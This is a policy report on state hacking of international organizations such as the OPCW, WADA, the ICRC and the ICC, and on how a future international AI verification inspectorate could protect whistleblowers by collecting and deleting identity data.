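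On 4 October Bijleveld and Eichelsheim presented the operation to the press alongside the British ambassador, and the Americans announced their indictment the same day. The Dutch foreign ministry summoned Russia's chargé d'affaires. Two weeks later, ministers told the lower house of the Dutch parliament that the leaders of the EU's main institutions and of NATO had issued statements of support. The foreign minister, Stef Blok, said in December that Russia's only retaliation had been to summon the Dutch ambassador.

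The indictment charges all seven officers with conspiracy to commit computer fraud, which carries up to five years in prison, and with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, which carry up to 20 years each. The five members of Unit 26165 also face charges of aggravated identity theft. Yermakov, who researched the victims online, faces five further counts of wire fraud.

None of these crimes is specific to international organizations. Prosecutors brought the case in western Pennsylvania, where one of the alleged victims, the nuclear company Westinghouse, has its headquarters. An inspectorate may find no prosecutor willing to take its case unless the hackers have also harmed someone in a country prepared to charge them.

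The EU's sanctions followed on 30 July 2020 and covered six people, including the four men from The Hague, and three entities. They were the first the EU had imposed for cyberattacks. The sanctions ban the men from travelling to the EU, freeze any assets they have there, and forbid Europeans to give them money. In *EU imposes the first ever sanctions against cyber-attacks* (2020), the EU's diplomatic service distinguished such sanctions from holding a foreign state responsible. The EU could therefore punish four Russian officers for an official mission without formally blaming Russia, which probably made it easier for its member governments to agree.

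### Evidence that most investigators lack

The Dutch had the men, their equipment and their travel records. Clingendael Spectator's *Heads rolling at the GRU* points out that the four had flown directly from Moscow under their own names. The EU's sanctions list shows that all four passports were valid from the same day in April 2017.

Investigators could also compare the seized devices with evidence from the victims. The US Department of Justice credits a separate Canadian police investigation and help from Swiss prosecutors.

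After most remote intrusions, investigators have only the victim's computers to examine. Those were not enough to identify the intruders at the UN's European offices or the Geneva hotel. Bijleveld told MPs that attribution was possible but technically very complex.

A government that knows who was responsible may still not say all it knows. On the day of the Dutch debate, the United States and Britain accused China of a hacking campaign. Blok supported them but would not say whether the Netherlands had been a target, because the Chinese would be very interested in his answer. Publishing the evidence from The Hague told the GRU less, since it already knew that the Dutch had caught its team and kept its equipment.

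### What happened to the officers

None of the seven appears to have stood trial, and Russia does not extradite its citizens. According to the Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/886* (2025), the four men expelled from the Netherlands were all in Moscow. The other three, Yermakov, Malyshev and Badin, were already under indictment over the 2016 American election when the October 2018 charges were announced. The EU added Badin to its sanctions list in October 2020 for hacking the German parliament, together with Igor Kostyukov, who was still head of the GRU in 2025.

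Serebriakov, who had tried to break into the OPCW's Wi-Fi, was promoted. According to the EU, he has led Sandworm, a hacking group affiliated with the GRU's Unit 74455, since spring 2022. MITRE ATT&CK's *Sandworm Team* notes that the United States charged six officers from that unit in October 2020 over attacks that included a remote operation against the OPCW in 2018. The unit had also maintained the accounts that published athletes' medical records in 2016.

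### Does naming the attackers deter them?

Bijleveld told MPs that exposing such operations would gradually make the Netherlands a less attractive target, and the EEAS says that sanctions have a deterrent effect, but neither offered evidence.

The GRU's hackers later attacked an organization working on Ukraine and companies that deliver aid to the country, which suggests that these measures did not deter the GRU. The EU's 2025 regulation justifies keeping the four men on the list partly on the grounds that the GRU "remains active in carrying out cyber-attacks". The Council of the European Union's *Council Implementing Regulation implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/796* (2026), dated 7 July, says the same of the GRU's Unit 74455 and lists eight more people and four more entities, several of them linked to the GRU.

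The main weakness of this evidence is that nobody can count the attacks a government decided against. Russia has also been at war since 2022, and may now accept consequences that would have deterred it in peacetime. No other GRU team is publicly known to have been caught outside an international organization since 2018. Exposure may have discouraged such trips, or the GRU may have become better at avoiding capture. On the available evidence, public attribution has not deterred the GRU from hacking in general, and it is unknown whether it has deterred close-access operations.

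### Does exposure disrupt their work?

The Dutch government's main stated aim was to make it harder for these GRU officers to work abroad, and it probably succeeded. Border officials can now look up their names and dates of birth, and the Russians risk arrest in any country that would extradite them to the United States. The GRU also lost a set of equipment and had to assume that the Dutch had read everything on it.

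Publicity can also help possible victims understand the threat. Erik de Jong of the Dutch security company Fox-IT told Computer Weekly (*Detail of Dutch reaction to Russian cyber attack made public deliberately*) that security companies had warned about espionage for years but outsiders found it hard to picture. An antenna under a jacket in a hire car is easier to explain to an organization's director than a list of suspicious internet addresses.

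However, the GRU can replace the four officers, and a commentator in the Dutch trade magazine Computable predicted that it would learn from the affair. GRU hackers have since broken into an office's Wi-Fi through a neighbour's computer, although no public evidence shows that they adopted this method because of the Hague affair. The July 2026 EU text also describes another GRU unit using a private company to pay for servers and work with outside hackers, which would make the unit's role harder to see.

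Exposure probably delays attackers, which helps only if the target improves its defences before the next attempt. De Jong also warned that the MIVD had shown the public the attackers' mistakes but not what went right for them. An organization that bases its defences only on the published mistakes may miss the methods that worked.

### Does it build norms?

Repeated public condemnation might eventually establish a norm against attacking international organizations, and there are some signs of this. Digital Watch's *Council of the EU extends cyber sanctions framework until 2027* reports that the EU's cyber sanctions list had grown to 19 people and seven entities by May 2026. The EU can also use these sanctions in response to attacks on international organizations. The Brussels Times' *8 non-EU countries align with EU cyber-sanctions* (2026) reported that eight countries outside the EU said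 they would follow the renewed measures.

The strongest objection is that governments apply the norm selectively. In the Dutch debate, Sadet Karabulut, a Socialist MP, condemned the Russian operation and asked whether ministers thought American spying on the UN and the IAEA was just as shameful. A governing-party MP had already told her that the cases were not comparable, because the OPCW was investigating chemical attacks that had killed people. Blok replied that the Netherlands would object to any country, even an ally, spying on its territory, but he did not condemn the American operations.

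His answer would cover the organizations in The Hague but not the UN in New York or the IAEA in Vienna. It also ties the norm to where the spying happens, which is little help when an intelligence service can spy from its own country. So far, public attribution has done more to unite Western governments against Russia than to establish a rule they apply to themselves. An AI inspectorate would also need protection from the United States and China, and few of its member states would be eager to sanction either.

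### Why organizations rarely name a state

After the Dutch disclosure, the OPCW thanked the Netherlands, its host country, for acting, according to UN News' *Dutch authorities brief world chemical weapons watchdog on alleged Russian cyber attack*. The OPCW could leave the accusation to governments. The Red Cross and the ICC have also declined to say who attacked them.

The state responsible for an attack may be a member that votes on the organization's budget, or one whose permission inspectors need to enter a site. The organization also may not own the evidence of who did it. According to CCDCOE, after the ICC's 2023 breach the Dutch cybersecurity centre supported the investigation and Dutch police ran the criminal case. A national service might tell an organization who was behind an attack but refuse to let it publish the proof. If the organization then accused a state, it would be asking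 its other members to trust a rival government's intelligence.

Organizations sometimes name a country when they can check the evidence themselves, as the IAEA did when it accused Iran of collecting its confidential documents. An AI inspectorate could publish what it knows about how an intrusion happened and which files were affected, even if it can't yet prove who did it. Governments that had evidence and were willing to show it could then make the accusation.

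### What international law prohibits

No general treaty bans espionage. The *Tallinn Manual*, a non-binding guide to cyber operations written by legal experts, holds that spying in peacetime is not unlawful in itself, although the way a state does it may be. Blok similarly told parliament that gathering intelligence was not in itself forbidden. Bijleveld's letter of 4 October accused the GRU of undermining the international legal order but did not identify a specific rule that the officers had broken.

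A foreign agent who hacks the OPCW's network from a car park in The Hague probably violates Dutch sovereignty, but the OPCW can't make the same claim for itself because it has no territory. International organizations rely instead on treaties that grant them privileges and immunities, such as the 1946 convention that protects the UN's premises and property from interference. These treaties bind only the states that join them. Russia, Israel and the United States have not joined the ICC, so they can argue that they never agreed to respect its files.

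Most of these treaties predate computer networks, so it is unclear how far their protection extends, even for states that have joined them. Governments can dispute whether the treaties forbid copying files or tapping cables, but destroying or altering evidence is easier to condemn.

In the Dutch debate, Kees Verhoeven, a liberal MP, called for a digital counterpart to the Geneva Conventions. Blok objected that existing law already applied online, and that asking for a new treaty could suggest otherwise, which would suit the states that break the law. His concern is reasonable, but repeating that the law applies does not settle how it applies to copying files.

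The founders of an AI inspectorate could agree to forbid members from intercepting its communications, copying its files or trying to identify its sources, wherever and however they do it. That would not stop a determined intelligence service, but the inspectorate would not have to argue about whether the spying was legal.

### Little help for an exposed source

In October 2018 the FBI seized the web domains of the Fancy Bears' Hack Team to limit further exposure of the athletes' private lives. By then the first medical records had been public for more than two years, and taking down the site could not recover copies people had already made.

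The response did even less for Yuliya Stepanova, the whistleblower whose WADA account someone had opened, because it could not make her address secret again. WADA's prompt warning and a new home helped her more, and both came two years before the charges. Knowing who was responsible can help a source decide whether to move or stop travelling, but only if someone tells the source in time.

A government can also offer an exposed source a safe place to live, which may matter more than prosecuting the hackers. Six years after the United States charged the GRU officers, the country had still not decided Stepanova's asylum application.

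## What the cases share, and who would want an AI inspectorate's files

Sanctions and indictments came too late to protect Yuliya Stepanova and would probably come too late to protect an AI whistleblower. An inspectorate would do better to work out in advance who might attack it and how. The table shows what is public about the eight cases. Some rows combine several operations, and "unknown" means nobody has published a reliable answer.

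| Target | Data sought | State named or suspected | Route | Dwell time | Who discovered it | When disclosed | Known use of the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPCW, 2018 | Unconfirmed; probably files on Salisbury or Douma | Russia, named by three governments | Wi-Fi attack from a parked car | None; stopped before entry | Dutch military intelligence | October 2018, six months later | None |
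| WADA, 2016 | Medical records; a whistleblower's account | Russia, named for the wider campaign; nobody charged over the whistleblower's account | Phishing; a password captured in Rio | At least 15 days for the medical records; otherwise unknown | WADA, for the whistleblower's account; unknown for the larger theft | August and September 2016 | Publication of medical records, some altered |
| UN delegations and leaders, and the IAEA's director, from 1997 or earlier | Voting plans and private conversations | United States and Britain, named by insiders and leaked files | Intercepted calls, a tapped internet line, decrypted video conferences | Unknown | Insiders in both governments | 2003 to 2016 | Negotiating over Iraq; a failed attempt to remove the IAEA's director |
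| Hotels for the Iran talks, 2014–15 | Probably the negotiations | Israel, suspected; denies it | Malware on hotel computers; entry method unknown | Unknown | Kaspersky Lab | June 2015 | Unknown |
| IAEA, by 2004 | Inspectors' questions and evidence | Iran, named by the IAEA and Israel; denies it | Unknown | Unknown | Apparently Israel, in files it seized in 2018 | May 2022, about 18 years later | Preparing for an inspection at Arak |
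| UN offices in Vienna and Geneva, 2019 | User directories; perhaps emails and personal data | None | SharePoint flaw that already had a fix | About six weeks | Apparently UN technicians | January 2020, through a leak | Unknown |
| Red Cross (ICRC), 2021–22 | Tracing records of 515,000 people | None | Zoho flaw that already had a fix | 70 days | A security company working for the ICRC | January 2022, one day later | None known |
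| ICC, 2015–25 | Unconfirmed for the intern and the network intrusions; evidence on Palestinian cases | Russia for the false intern; Israel for surveillance, which it denies; none for the network intrusions | False identity; phone surveillance; unknown for the network | Unknown | Dutch intelligence, journalists and the Court itself | From a few days to about nine years later | Israel reportedly prepared legal arguments; otherwise unknown |

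### What recurs

The entry method is public for only three of the remote break-ins into organizations' own systems. At the UN in 2019 and the Red Cross in 2021, intruders used flaws that the software makers had already fixed. At WADA they used stolen passwords. None of the three is known to have needed a zero-day, so prompt patching and a second login check would have made all of them harder. These cases may leave out the most skilled attackers, because nobody has publicly explained how the ICC intrusions or the IAEA theft were carried out.

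Outsiders often found the spying before the victim did. Dutch intelligence caught both the team at the OPCW and the false intern at the ICC, and Kaspersky found the malware in the hotels. But the ICC detected its two network intrusions itself, and WADA noticed that someone had opened Stepanova's account. The pattern is probably weaker than the public record suggests, because an organization that finds an intruder can keep quiet about it, as the UN tried to do in 2019. Relying on outsiders means waiting until they are ready to share what they know. Israel, for example, gave the press the IAEA papers while it was opposing a new nuclear deal with Iran.

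Much of the spying took place away from the organizations' headquarters. Spies stole an anti-doping official's password at the Rio Olympics, diplomats stayed in hotels with infected computers, and Israeli analysts reportedly read evidence meant for the ICC by hacking the phones of the people collecting it.

### Where the cases differ

Russia and Iran spied on bodies that were investigating them, and so, reportedly, did Israel at the ICC. In the UN case, the United States was the host and a powerful member. If Israel was behind Duqu 2.0, it was spying on talks it was not part of. An inspected state mainly needs to learn what the inspectors know about it, while a host or a rival may benefit from files on almost anyone.

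Only WADA's attackers are known to have published what they took, and WADA learned of the larger theft the day after the first records appeared. If intruders read the files but publish nothing, the victim gets no such warning.

### What AI verification proposals offer whistleblowers

No international body exists to verify an AI agreement. The most detailed plans come from researchers, including several at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants governments to halt work towards AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) offer a full draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* but concede that the political will for it is missing. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) leaves open who the "verification authorities"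 would be.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an obvious model for an AI inspectorate, and *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through its methods one by one to see what they could offer. But Scher and colleagues point out that the IAEA's rules do not protect an informant whose own government retaliates, so the informant has to rely on that country's laws.

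The MIRI draft agreement tries to fill the gap with a technical body that would run confidential channels and also accept anonymous reports. It would protect employees, contractors, suppliers and officials, and relatives at risk. Member states would have to forbid retaliation, treat non-disclosure agreements as void when someone reports a violation, and offer informants and their families asylum and safe passage. Staff could reveal an informant's identity only when "strictly necessary", and an unauthorised disclosure would itself violate the draft agreement.

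Another clause in the same article undermines these promises by requiring the technical body to give the United States and China everything it receives or generates, unfiltered. Read literally, that includes whistleblowers' reports and perhaps their names. Most leading AI developers are in those two countries, so a report about a developer would usually go to that developer's own government. Nothing in the article settles which rule prevails. Scher and colleagues are probably right to expect both powers to insist on checking compliance for themselves, but under this clause neither government would need to steal the files.

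The draft's procedure for short-notice inspections has a similar weakness. An executive council, initially made up of only the United States and China, would consider the evidence and have to approve any inspection unanimously. If an engineer reported a secret training run at a Chinese company, China's representative could read the evidence and then block the inspection.

Scher lists 28 ways to check limits on AI research and puts whistleblowers first among the ways to find secret projects. He cites an estimate that about half of the technical innovations behind two well-known models required less computing power than eight high-end chips provide. He knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster that small, so someone would have to report them. He suggests encouraging people to come forward by copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10 to 30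 per cent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than two billion dollars since 2010.

Scher also suggests monitoring software on researchers' work devices and secure offices where they could not bring a phone. Both would make it harder for a whistleblower to report in secret. If the company or its government could read the monitoring logs, it could see who had opened the relevant files.

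*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates whistleblower programmes as highly feasible and estimates they would take less than a year to prepare. That timeline is plausible for opening an office and hiring staff. The plan also requires channels that can withstand intense state surveillance, and building those within a year is less plausible, since the UN and the Red Cross struggled to keep ordinary servers patched.

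Baker and colleagues propose that employees meet the inspectors regularly and check some of their employer's declarations in confidence. If everyone has to attend, a guest list or lobby camera reveals much less about who reported a violation. They also suggest that developers could be required to train AI agents to report violations, in case agents take over most of the engineering. A company could remove that behaviour, but the people who did so would know about the violation and could report it themselves.

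Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) give the most sceptical account in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They imagine a scheme in which people with knowledge of a state's AI work regularly travel to a neutral site, where each gives as little as a yes or no. The operators combine the answers before anyone sees them. Even then, the state could hide the violation from the people taking part, choose only loyal ones, or threaten their families. In a footnote, Harack and colleagues add that the state's intelligence service might find out who had spoken despite very strict security. They conclude that whistleblowing can help in open settings such as academic research, but do not count on it for militaries or secret government projects.

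Scher is more hopeful about secret projects, where he expects whistleblowers and intelligence gathering to work best. The two views are compatible if such informants are rare but nothing else works better. Each informant would then be very valuable to the inspectorate, so the accused state would try hard to find them. The eight cases suggest that spying on the inspectorate deserves more than a brief mention.

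### Four likely attackers

The accused state would want to know what the inspectors had learned and who had told them. Iran's theft from the IAEA is the closest case, since Iranian officials had the inspectors' questions about Arak three days before the visit. The Arak file exposed no informant, but a whistleblower's report could expose someone who may live within the accused government's reach. Advance warning would also be more useful to a state hiding AI research, because staff can delete files much faster than they can conceal a reactor. The MIRI draft gives a state 24 hours to admit inspectors. Other countries could watch the site and search anyone leaving, but people inside could still delete the evidence.

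None of the eight cases involved a company as the attacker. The closest parallel to an accused company is in the WADA case, where the agency's old rules would have required it to pass Vitaly Stepanov's allegations to the sports bodies he was accusing. Those bodies are not known to have hacked anyone, though, and the GRU had resources that few companies could match. A company that hacked an inspectorate would also risk prosecution. It might not need to hack anyone to identify a whistleblower, since it already has its employees' emails, door records and file logs, and a few details from the inspectors' questions could be enough to narrow down the suspects. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) found that half of the whistleblowers studied had first reported the problem internally, and an employee who had already complained to a manager would be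 an obvious suspect.

A rival state or company might want the technical material that a whistleblower had supplied as evidence, such as training code, and have no interest in the violation itself. The nearest parallel is the break-in at Kaspersky, where the makers of Duqu 2.0 apparently wanted to study the company's technology. Kaspersky was guarding its own secrets, but an inspectorate could hold material from several competing developers. Scher notes that secrets about AI methods are often small pieces of knowledge, so even a small file could be useful to a rival. Read literally, the MIRI draft would give China such evidence about American companies and give the United States such evidence about Chinese ones. Developers that expected this would have good reason to oppose the agreement.

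The host could intercept the inspectorate's communications from outside the building, as the United States did at the UN. The known American operations there sought diplomatic information, but a host whose own leading AI developers were under inspection might search the intercepted traffic for a whistleblower's calls.

### How much harm has hacking done to whistleblowers?

Nobody has publicly shown that a whistleblower was physically harmed because someone hacked an international organization. Stepanova had to move house but was not hurt. The Red Cross had found no misuse of its tracing records by June 2022, and there is no public evidence that the ICC intrusions led to attacks on witnesses. A sceptic could therefore argue that an inspectorate should spend its money on lawyers and asylum instead of elaborate secrecy.

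However, the record contains very few tests of whether hacking leads to harm for whistleblowers. Stepanova is the only whistleblower in the eight cases whose account is known to have been opened, and she was already living abroad at a secret address. An engineer still working for the accused company would be much easier to reach. Harm would also be hard to trace to a hack, because a government can arrest an informant on an unrelated charge and has no reason to admit that it read the inspectors' files.

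Whistleblowers often suffer once their employers know who they are. In Beri and Baker's sample, between 57 and 67 per cent faced retaliation, and four of the 30 received death threats. The sample came from lists of famous cases, and only 13 per cent had reported anonymously, so these figures probably do not represent whistleblowers in general. The study was not about hacked organizations, but it gives some idea of what could follow if a hack revealed a whistleblower's name.

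A breach could also reduce the information an inspectorate receives, even if nobody retaliates. Fear of retaliation discouraged more than 40 per cent of the people in the sample, all of whom eventually reported. The sample leaves out anyone too afraid to report at all. After a well-publicised theft of its files, an inspectorate might hear from fewer people, and it would have no way to count the reports it never received.

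The sceptic is still right that secrecy cannot replace other help. Most people in the sample had not reported anonymously, so they needed legal protection and an income more than a secure server.

### Would more money be enough?

*An Unclassified CIA System Was Breached in a Cyberattack, AP Source Says* (Associated Press, 2026) reported on 24 November that it was unclear who was responsible or what information the breach had exposed. The system supported open-source intelligence work. *Unclassified intel system hit by hackers, affecting CIA, ODNI* (Starks, 2026) reported that the breach also affected the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the American intelligence agencies, but that a source said no other systems were currently at risk. The office said the breach had not disrupted classified systems, according to *CIA Cybersecurity Breach* (Santos, 2026), a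 review of the early coverage. It is unknown when the intruders entered the system or how long they went undetected.

American intelligence agencies have far more money and expertise than any international organization, and someone still broke into one of their systems. The breach does not show that the money was wasted, especially as nobody has explained how the intruders got in. The agencies keep classified material on separate systems, which may have limited the damage, much as separate servers kept the intruders at the Red Cross out of the rest of its network.

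More staff might have helped the UN and the Red Cross install the fixes they missed. A larger budget would have done less to prevent a tap on a telephone company's line, malware in a hotel, or surveillance of a Palestinian human rights worker's phone, because the organizations controlled none of that equipment. Better funding would probably reduce the number of successful attacks on an AI inspectorate, but the inspectorate should still expect someone to read some of its files eventually.

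## Keeping as little as possible about who the whistleblower is

An AI inspectorate that expects intruders to read some of its files eventually can still limit what those files reveal. It can practise data minimisation, which means collecting only the personal data a task requires and deleting it when the task is done. Even an intruder who gets past every other defence can't steal a name that the inspectorate never collected or has already deleted. However, holding less information about whistleblowers also makes them harder to question, protect and believe.

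### What gives a source away

The most obvious identity data are names, contact details such as a telephone number or private email address, and the bank account for a reward. They are also the easiest to avoid holding, because an office has them only if it asks or the source volunteers them. Yuliya Stepanova had to give WADA her address because she was an athlete, but a tip about a hidden training run is just as useful without the engineer's address.

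Reporting leaves technical traces. A website can record a visitor's internet address and the time of the visit. The inspectorate can switch off its own logs, but it cannot delete records of the visit that others, such as the visitor's employer or telephone company, may have.

Files can also identify a source. Documents and photographs usually contain metadata, hidden details such as the author's name, the time of the last edit or where a picture was taken. SecureDrop's *Working with Documents*, a guide for news organizations that receive leaks through the SecureDrop software, warns that even a printout may contain watermarks or printer codes that a reader cannot see.

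Finally, even after the office has removed every name and all the metadata, a report may contain facts that only a few people know, which narrow down the suspects. According to the *Threat model* in the documentation for GlobaLeaks, a free whistleblowing system, the software cannot protect someone who submits material that only they owned or had recently viewed. Such facts are the hardest to remove because they are often what makes a report worth investigating.

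### Informants in American court files

The US federal courts have kept information about informants in ordinary case files. Lawyers and clerks upload documents to a shared electronic system, and the public can read most of them through a website called PACER. Judges seal sensitive documents, such as a search warrant that a suspect should not see yet. For years, the courts stored many sealed documents in the same system as the public ones, behind access controls.

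Hackers had access to sealed US federal court records for several years and searched specifically for them, according to Bloomberg's *Russian Hackers Lurked in US Courts for Years, Took Sealed Files* (2025). They used stolen login details and a flaw in an outdated server to get in. Two people familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that investigators had found evidence of a Russian state-sponsored group. The New York Times' *Russia is suspected to be behind breach of federal court filing system* (2025) reported that Russia was at least partly responsible, but that it was unclear whether its intelligence services or other countries had taken part.

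There is also no public confirmation that the hackers obtained informants' identities, though they certainly had the opportunity to learn some. Bloomberg's *Federal Courts Said to Suffer Hack Similar to Earlier Breach* reported that the vulnerable information could include informants' names. U.S. Courts' *Cybersecurity Measures Strengthened in Light of Attacks on Judiciary’s Case Management System* (2025) acknowledged that sealed filings could attract attackers, but The Record noted that the statement did not address whether the breach had exposed informants. More than a year later, Atlantic Council's *Any means necessary* (2026) still described informants' identities as at risk.

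Bloomberg's *Foreign Hackers Said to Access Sealed National Security Cases* (2025) reports that, according to one person, the hackers opened documents from pending, active and past cases. A court has good reasons to keep a record of how it reached a verdict, but a tip line has much less reason to keep an informant's name attached to a case it closed years ago.

CPO Magazine's *Sweeping Security Breach Hits a Federal Court Filing System* reported that the breach did not affect the details of the most highly protected witnesses, which were in a separate system. This is a brief press account of an unfinished investigation, but it is a good reason to keep names separate from case files.

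The same court computer system had been breached in 2020, after which officials told federal investigators to deliver search warrants by hand if they contained information about possible sources. Former Justice Department officials told The New York Times that such precautions helped but did not remove the risk, given the size of the system. US Senator Wyden (2025) complained in a letter to the chief justice that the latest hackers had reportedly used weaknesses discovered five years earlier, and that the judiciary had still not notified the people whose information was stolen in 2020.

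After the second breach became public, a federal court in New York moved sealed criminal filings to a separate drive. In September 2025 more than 20 courts stopped anyone from viewing sealed documents electronically, according to Bloomberg's *Judiciary Restricts Access to Sealed Records After Cyber Hack* (2025). These measures also made court records harder to use. Court Watch's *Chief Justice Stonewalls Congress on PACER Hack, Senator Says* found no uniform procedure for reviewing whether sealed paper documents should later become public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What to Make of the U.S. Federal Court Breach(es)* questioned whether filing new documents on paper would protect those already in the system. Because it could not protect documents that hackers had already copied, an inspectorate would have to separate or delete its whistleblowers' names before the first breach.

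### A report from receipt to closure

Suppose an engineer wants to tell the inspectorate that her employer has concealed a training run. The inspectorate should let her choose whether to give her name, with anonymity as the default, because she can give it later but cannot become anonymous again once she has given it.

Some systems give named reports more attention. GlobaLeaks distinguishes an anonymous tip-off, which recipients may follow up, from a formal report, which they must follow up and which cannot be anonymous. The EU's AI Office, which enforces parts of the European AI law, runs two channels. The European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool* lets people with a professional connection to an AI provider report anonymously. The Commission's *AI Act Complaints Tool* is open to anyone else, but requires them to identify themselves and leave contact details. An inspectorate should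 assess every report, named or anonymous, because a hidden training run is equally serious whoever describes it. It could ask for a name only when the source wants something that requires one, such as legal help.

The engineer then needs a way to receive questions without giving an email address. GlobaLeaks' *Application Security* describes a system that gives her a random 16-digit number when she submits her report. She later enters the number to read replies and answer them. The developers chose 16 digits because the number resembles a telephone number and is easier to hide among her papers. SecureDrop gives each source a codename instead of a number, and the AI Office's tool has a secure inbox.

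This works only if she comes back. Warning her about a breach is also harder, because the inspectorate has no number to call and the intruder may be reading the inbox. The inspectorate would have to publish a general notice, as the Red Cross did to reach people whose contact details were out of date.

To minimize technical traces, the inspectorate can accept reports through Tor, a network that hides a visitor's internet address by passing traffic through several computers. GlobaLeaks supports Tor and avoids recording details that could identify a whistleblower. If the engineer uses an ordinary browser instead, other companies may log her address. Someone watching the connection may also be able to tell from the traffic pattern that she is submitting a report, though not to read it. GlobaLeaks' *User interface* suggests blocking reports from people's workplaces. That would stop her from sending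 the report from her desk, but her employer's network could still record that she had tried. The inspectorate therefore has to advise potential sources before they visit its website.

The engineer attaches an internal document. GlobaLeaks keeps a file's metadata by default because it is part of the original evidence, and the date and author may help show that the document is genuine. The inspectorate could keep the original on a computer that never connects to a network and give its analysts a copy without the metadata. A typed summary would be safer, since it also leaves out watermarks and the engineer's writing style.

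Analysts also have to be careful about opening links or scanning QR codes in submitted documents. SecureDrop warns that using an internet-connected device to scan a QR code in a submission can alert outsiders and reveal the source. A company that suspected a leak could put a different link in each employee's copy of a memo and wait for someone to open one.

If the engineer does give her name, staff should replace it in the report with a code. They should keep the list that matches codes to names on a separate system, with different administrators and no connection to the case files. Encryption alone would not protect the list, as the Red Cross breach showed. SecureDrop's *Threat Model* describes a stronger arrangement, in which staff can decrypt submissions only with a key kept on an offline computer. An intruder on the server then could not read submissions that had already arrived.

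Very few people need to see the list. According to AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), three dedicated staff members at the AI Office receive all reports, and they need a whistleblower's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI, which helps AI insiders find legal advice, had some input into the channel's policies and says it cannot verify how well the protections work in practice. An inspectorate could adopt the same limits. Inspectors planning a visit need to know what to look for, but neither they nor the member states need the engineer's name.

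Sharing a report makes it harder to delete. The ECB, the euro area's central bank, must forward some of the reports it receives to national supervisors. It can then delete its own copy but has to rely on the supervisor to delete the forwarded copy. An inspectorate that has to refer a case elsewhere should send a summary without identity data whenever that is enough.

For any names it does keep, the inspectorate should also split the encryption key so that two or three officials have to act together to open the list. It should vet those officials carefully and repeatedly, because an intelligence service that recruits one of them may not need to hack anything.

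### When to delete

The inspectorate should delete the engineer's name as soon as it no longer needs to contact or protect her, even if the investigation continues. It can keep the report itself for longer, without the name. Staff often forget copies, so the rule has to cover emails, files that analysts have downloaded, USB sticks and backups. GlobaLeaks does not protect copies outside its system. Access Now's *Record Retentions*, from a helpline that advises activists on digital security, limits the helpline's encrypted backups to 30 days. If an inspectorate did the same, a name it deleted today could remain in a backup for another month.

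Existing reporting systems differ widely in how long they keep reports. The table includes two commercial products for employers, which their makers describe in Factorial's *Trust Channel deletion policy* and Whispli's *How can I configure retention policies?*

| System | Default period | How deletion works |
|---|---|---|
| GlobaLeaks | 90 days | Automatic; each channel can have its own period |
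| SecureDrop | None; each organization sets its own | Staff delete messages or the whole source account |
| EU AI Office's whistleblower tool | Not given in the Commission's public introduction | Not given there |
| Factorial | Three months after a complaint reaches its final status | A manager has to delete it |
| Whispli | Unlimited | Users can apply other periods when they archive a report |

The default retention period matters because busy staff may never change it. An unlimited period is the worst choice for an inspectorate because names are kept without anyone deciding to keep them. Factorial sets a short period, but the data stays if the manager forgets to delete it. Automatic deletion avoids both problems, although it may remove something the staff still need.

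SecureDrop lets staff delete a source's messages and files but leave the account open, so that the source can still log in and write again. When staff are sure the conversation is over, they can delete the account as well, which destroys everything the system holds about that person.

Shortening the retention period later may not delete old records. The GlobaLeaks user joaomarcosdm complained in *Expiration date change only applied to new reports* that a new expiry date did not affect reports already in the system. A developer replied that changing the dates of existing reports would be very difficult. Factorial also leaves the old dates on complaints already closed. An inspectorate that shortened its retention period after a few years would have to delete the earlier reports itself.

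A 90-day limit may also be too short for the report itself. The AI Office has committed to telling whistleblowers the results of its investigation within three months, or up to six in some cases. If it deleted everything after 90 days, some reports would be gone before the whistleblowers heard the results. An inspectorate could avoid this by deleting names after 90 days but keeping reports until a fixed time after it closes the case. The engineer could still use her receipt number to read the outcome.

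### How many names an intruder would find

Deleting names promptly can greatly reduce how many an inspectorate holds. If it receives 40 named reports a year and keeps them for ten years, it will have 400 identities on file. If it deletes each name after 90 days, roughly a quarter of a year, it will have about 10 at any time.

Suppose an intruder stays in the system for 70 days, as the hackers did at the Red Cross. About 8 more people would report in that time, so the intruder could learn about 408 names under the ten-year rule and about 18 under the 90-day rule.

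These figures assume that reports arrive at a steady rate, each comes from a different person, and the inspectorate has been open for at least ten years. They also assume that the intruder can read everything from the first day and that deletion removes every copy on time. The number of reports is invented because no such inspectorate exists. The comparison depends most on the assumptions about deletion and the length of the intrusion.

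If the intruder can also read backups that last another 30 days, the number of exposed names rises from 18 to about 21. If the inspectorate needs to keep names for six months, it rises from 18 to 28. Both figures are far below 408, so giving staff somewhat more time would sacrifice little of the benefit. A forgotten spreadsheet containing every name since the inspectorate opened would eliminate almost all of it.

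The relative advantage of deleting names shrinks as an intrusion gets longer. The hackers in the American courts had access for several years. If an intruder stayed at the inspectorate for two years, 80 new people would report in that time, and the intruder would get 480 names without deletion or 90 with it. Deletion would still protect the same 390 people, whose names were gone before the intruder arrived. But it cannot protect anyone who reports during the intrusion, so the inspectorate would also need good monitoring to find the intruder sooner.

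The remaining names are also likely to be the most sensitive, because these 18 people reported recently. Their cases may still be open, and many will still work for the company they accused. Some of the 390 older sources have changed jobs or moved abroad, although a government may take revenge years later. Deletion therefore reduces the number of people at risk by more than it reduces the total danger. The better way to protect recent sources is not to collect their names at all. If three quarters of the 40 people reported anonymously, the intruder would find only about 4 names under the 90-day rule.

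### What the inspectorate gives up

An anonymous source is harder to question. If the engineer did not say which data centre she meant and never returns to read the inspectors' message, they may have to drop the case. Deleting records also means the inspectors cannot go back to her to compare accounts if a colleague reports the same company a year later. They can reduce this loss by keeping a short note of the company, the allegation and the outcome, provided nothing in it could identify her.

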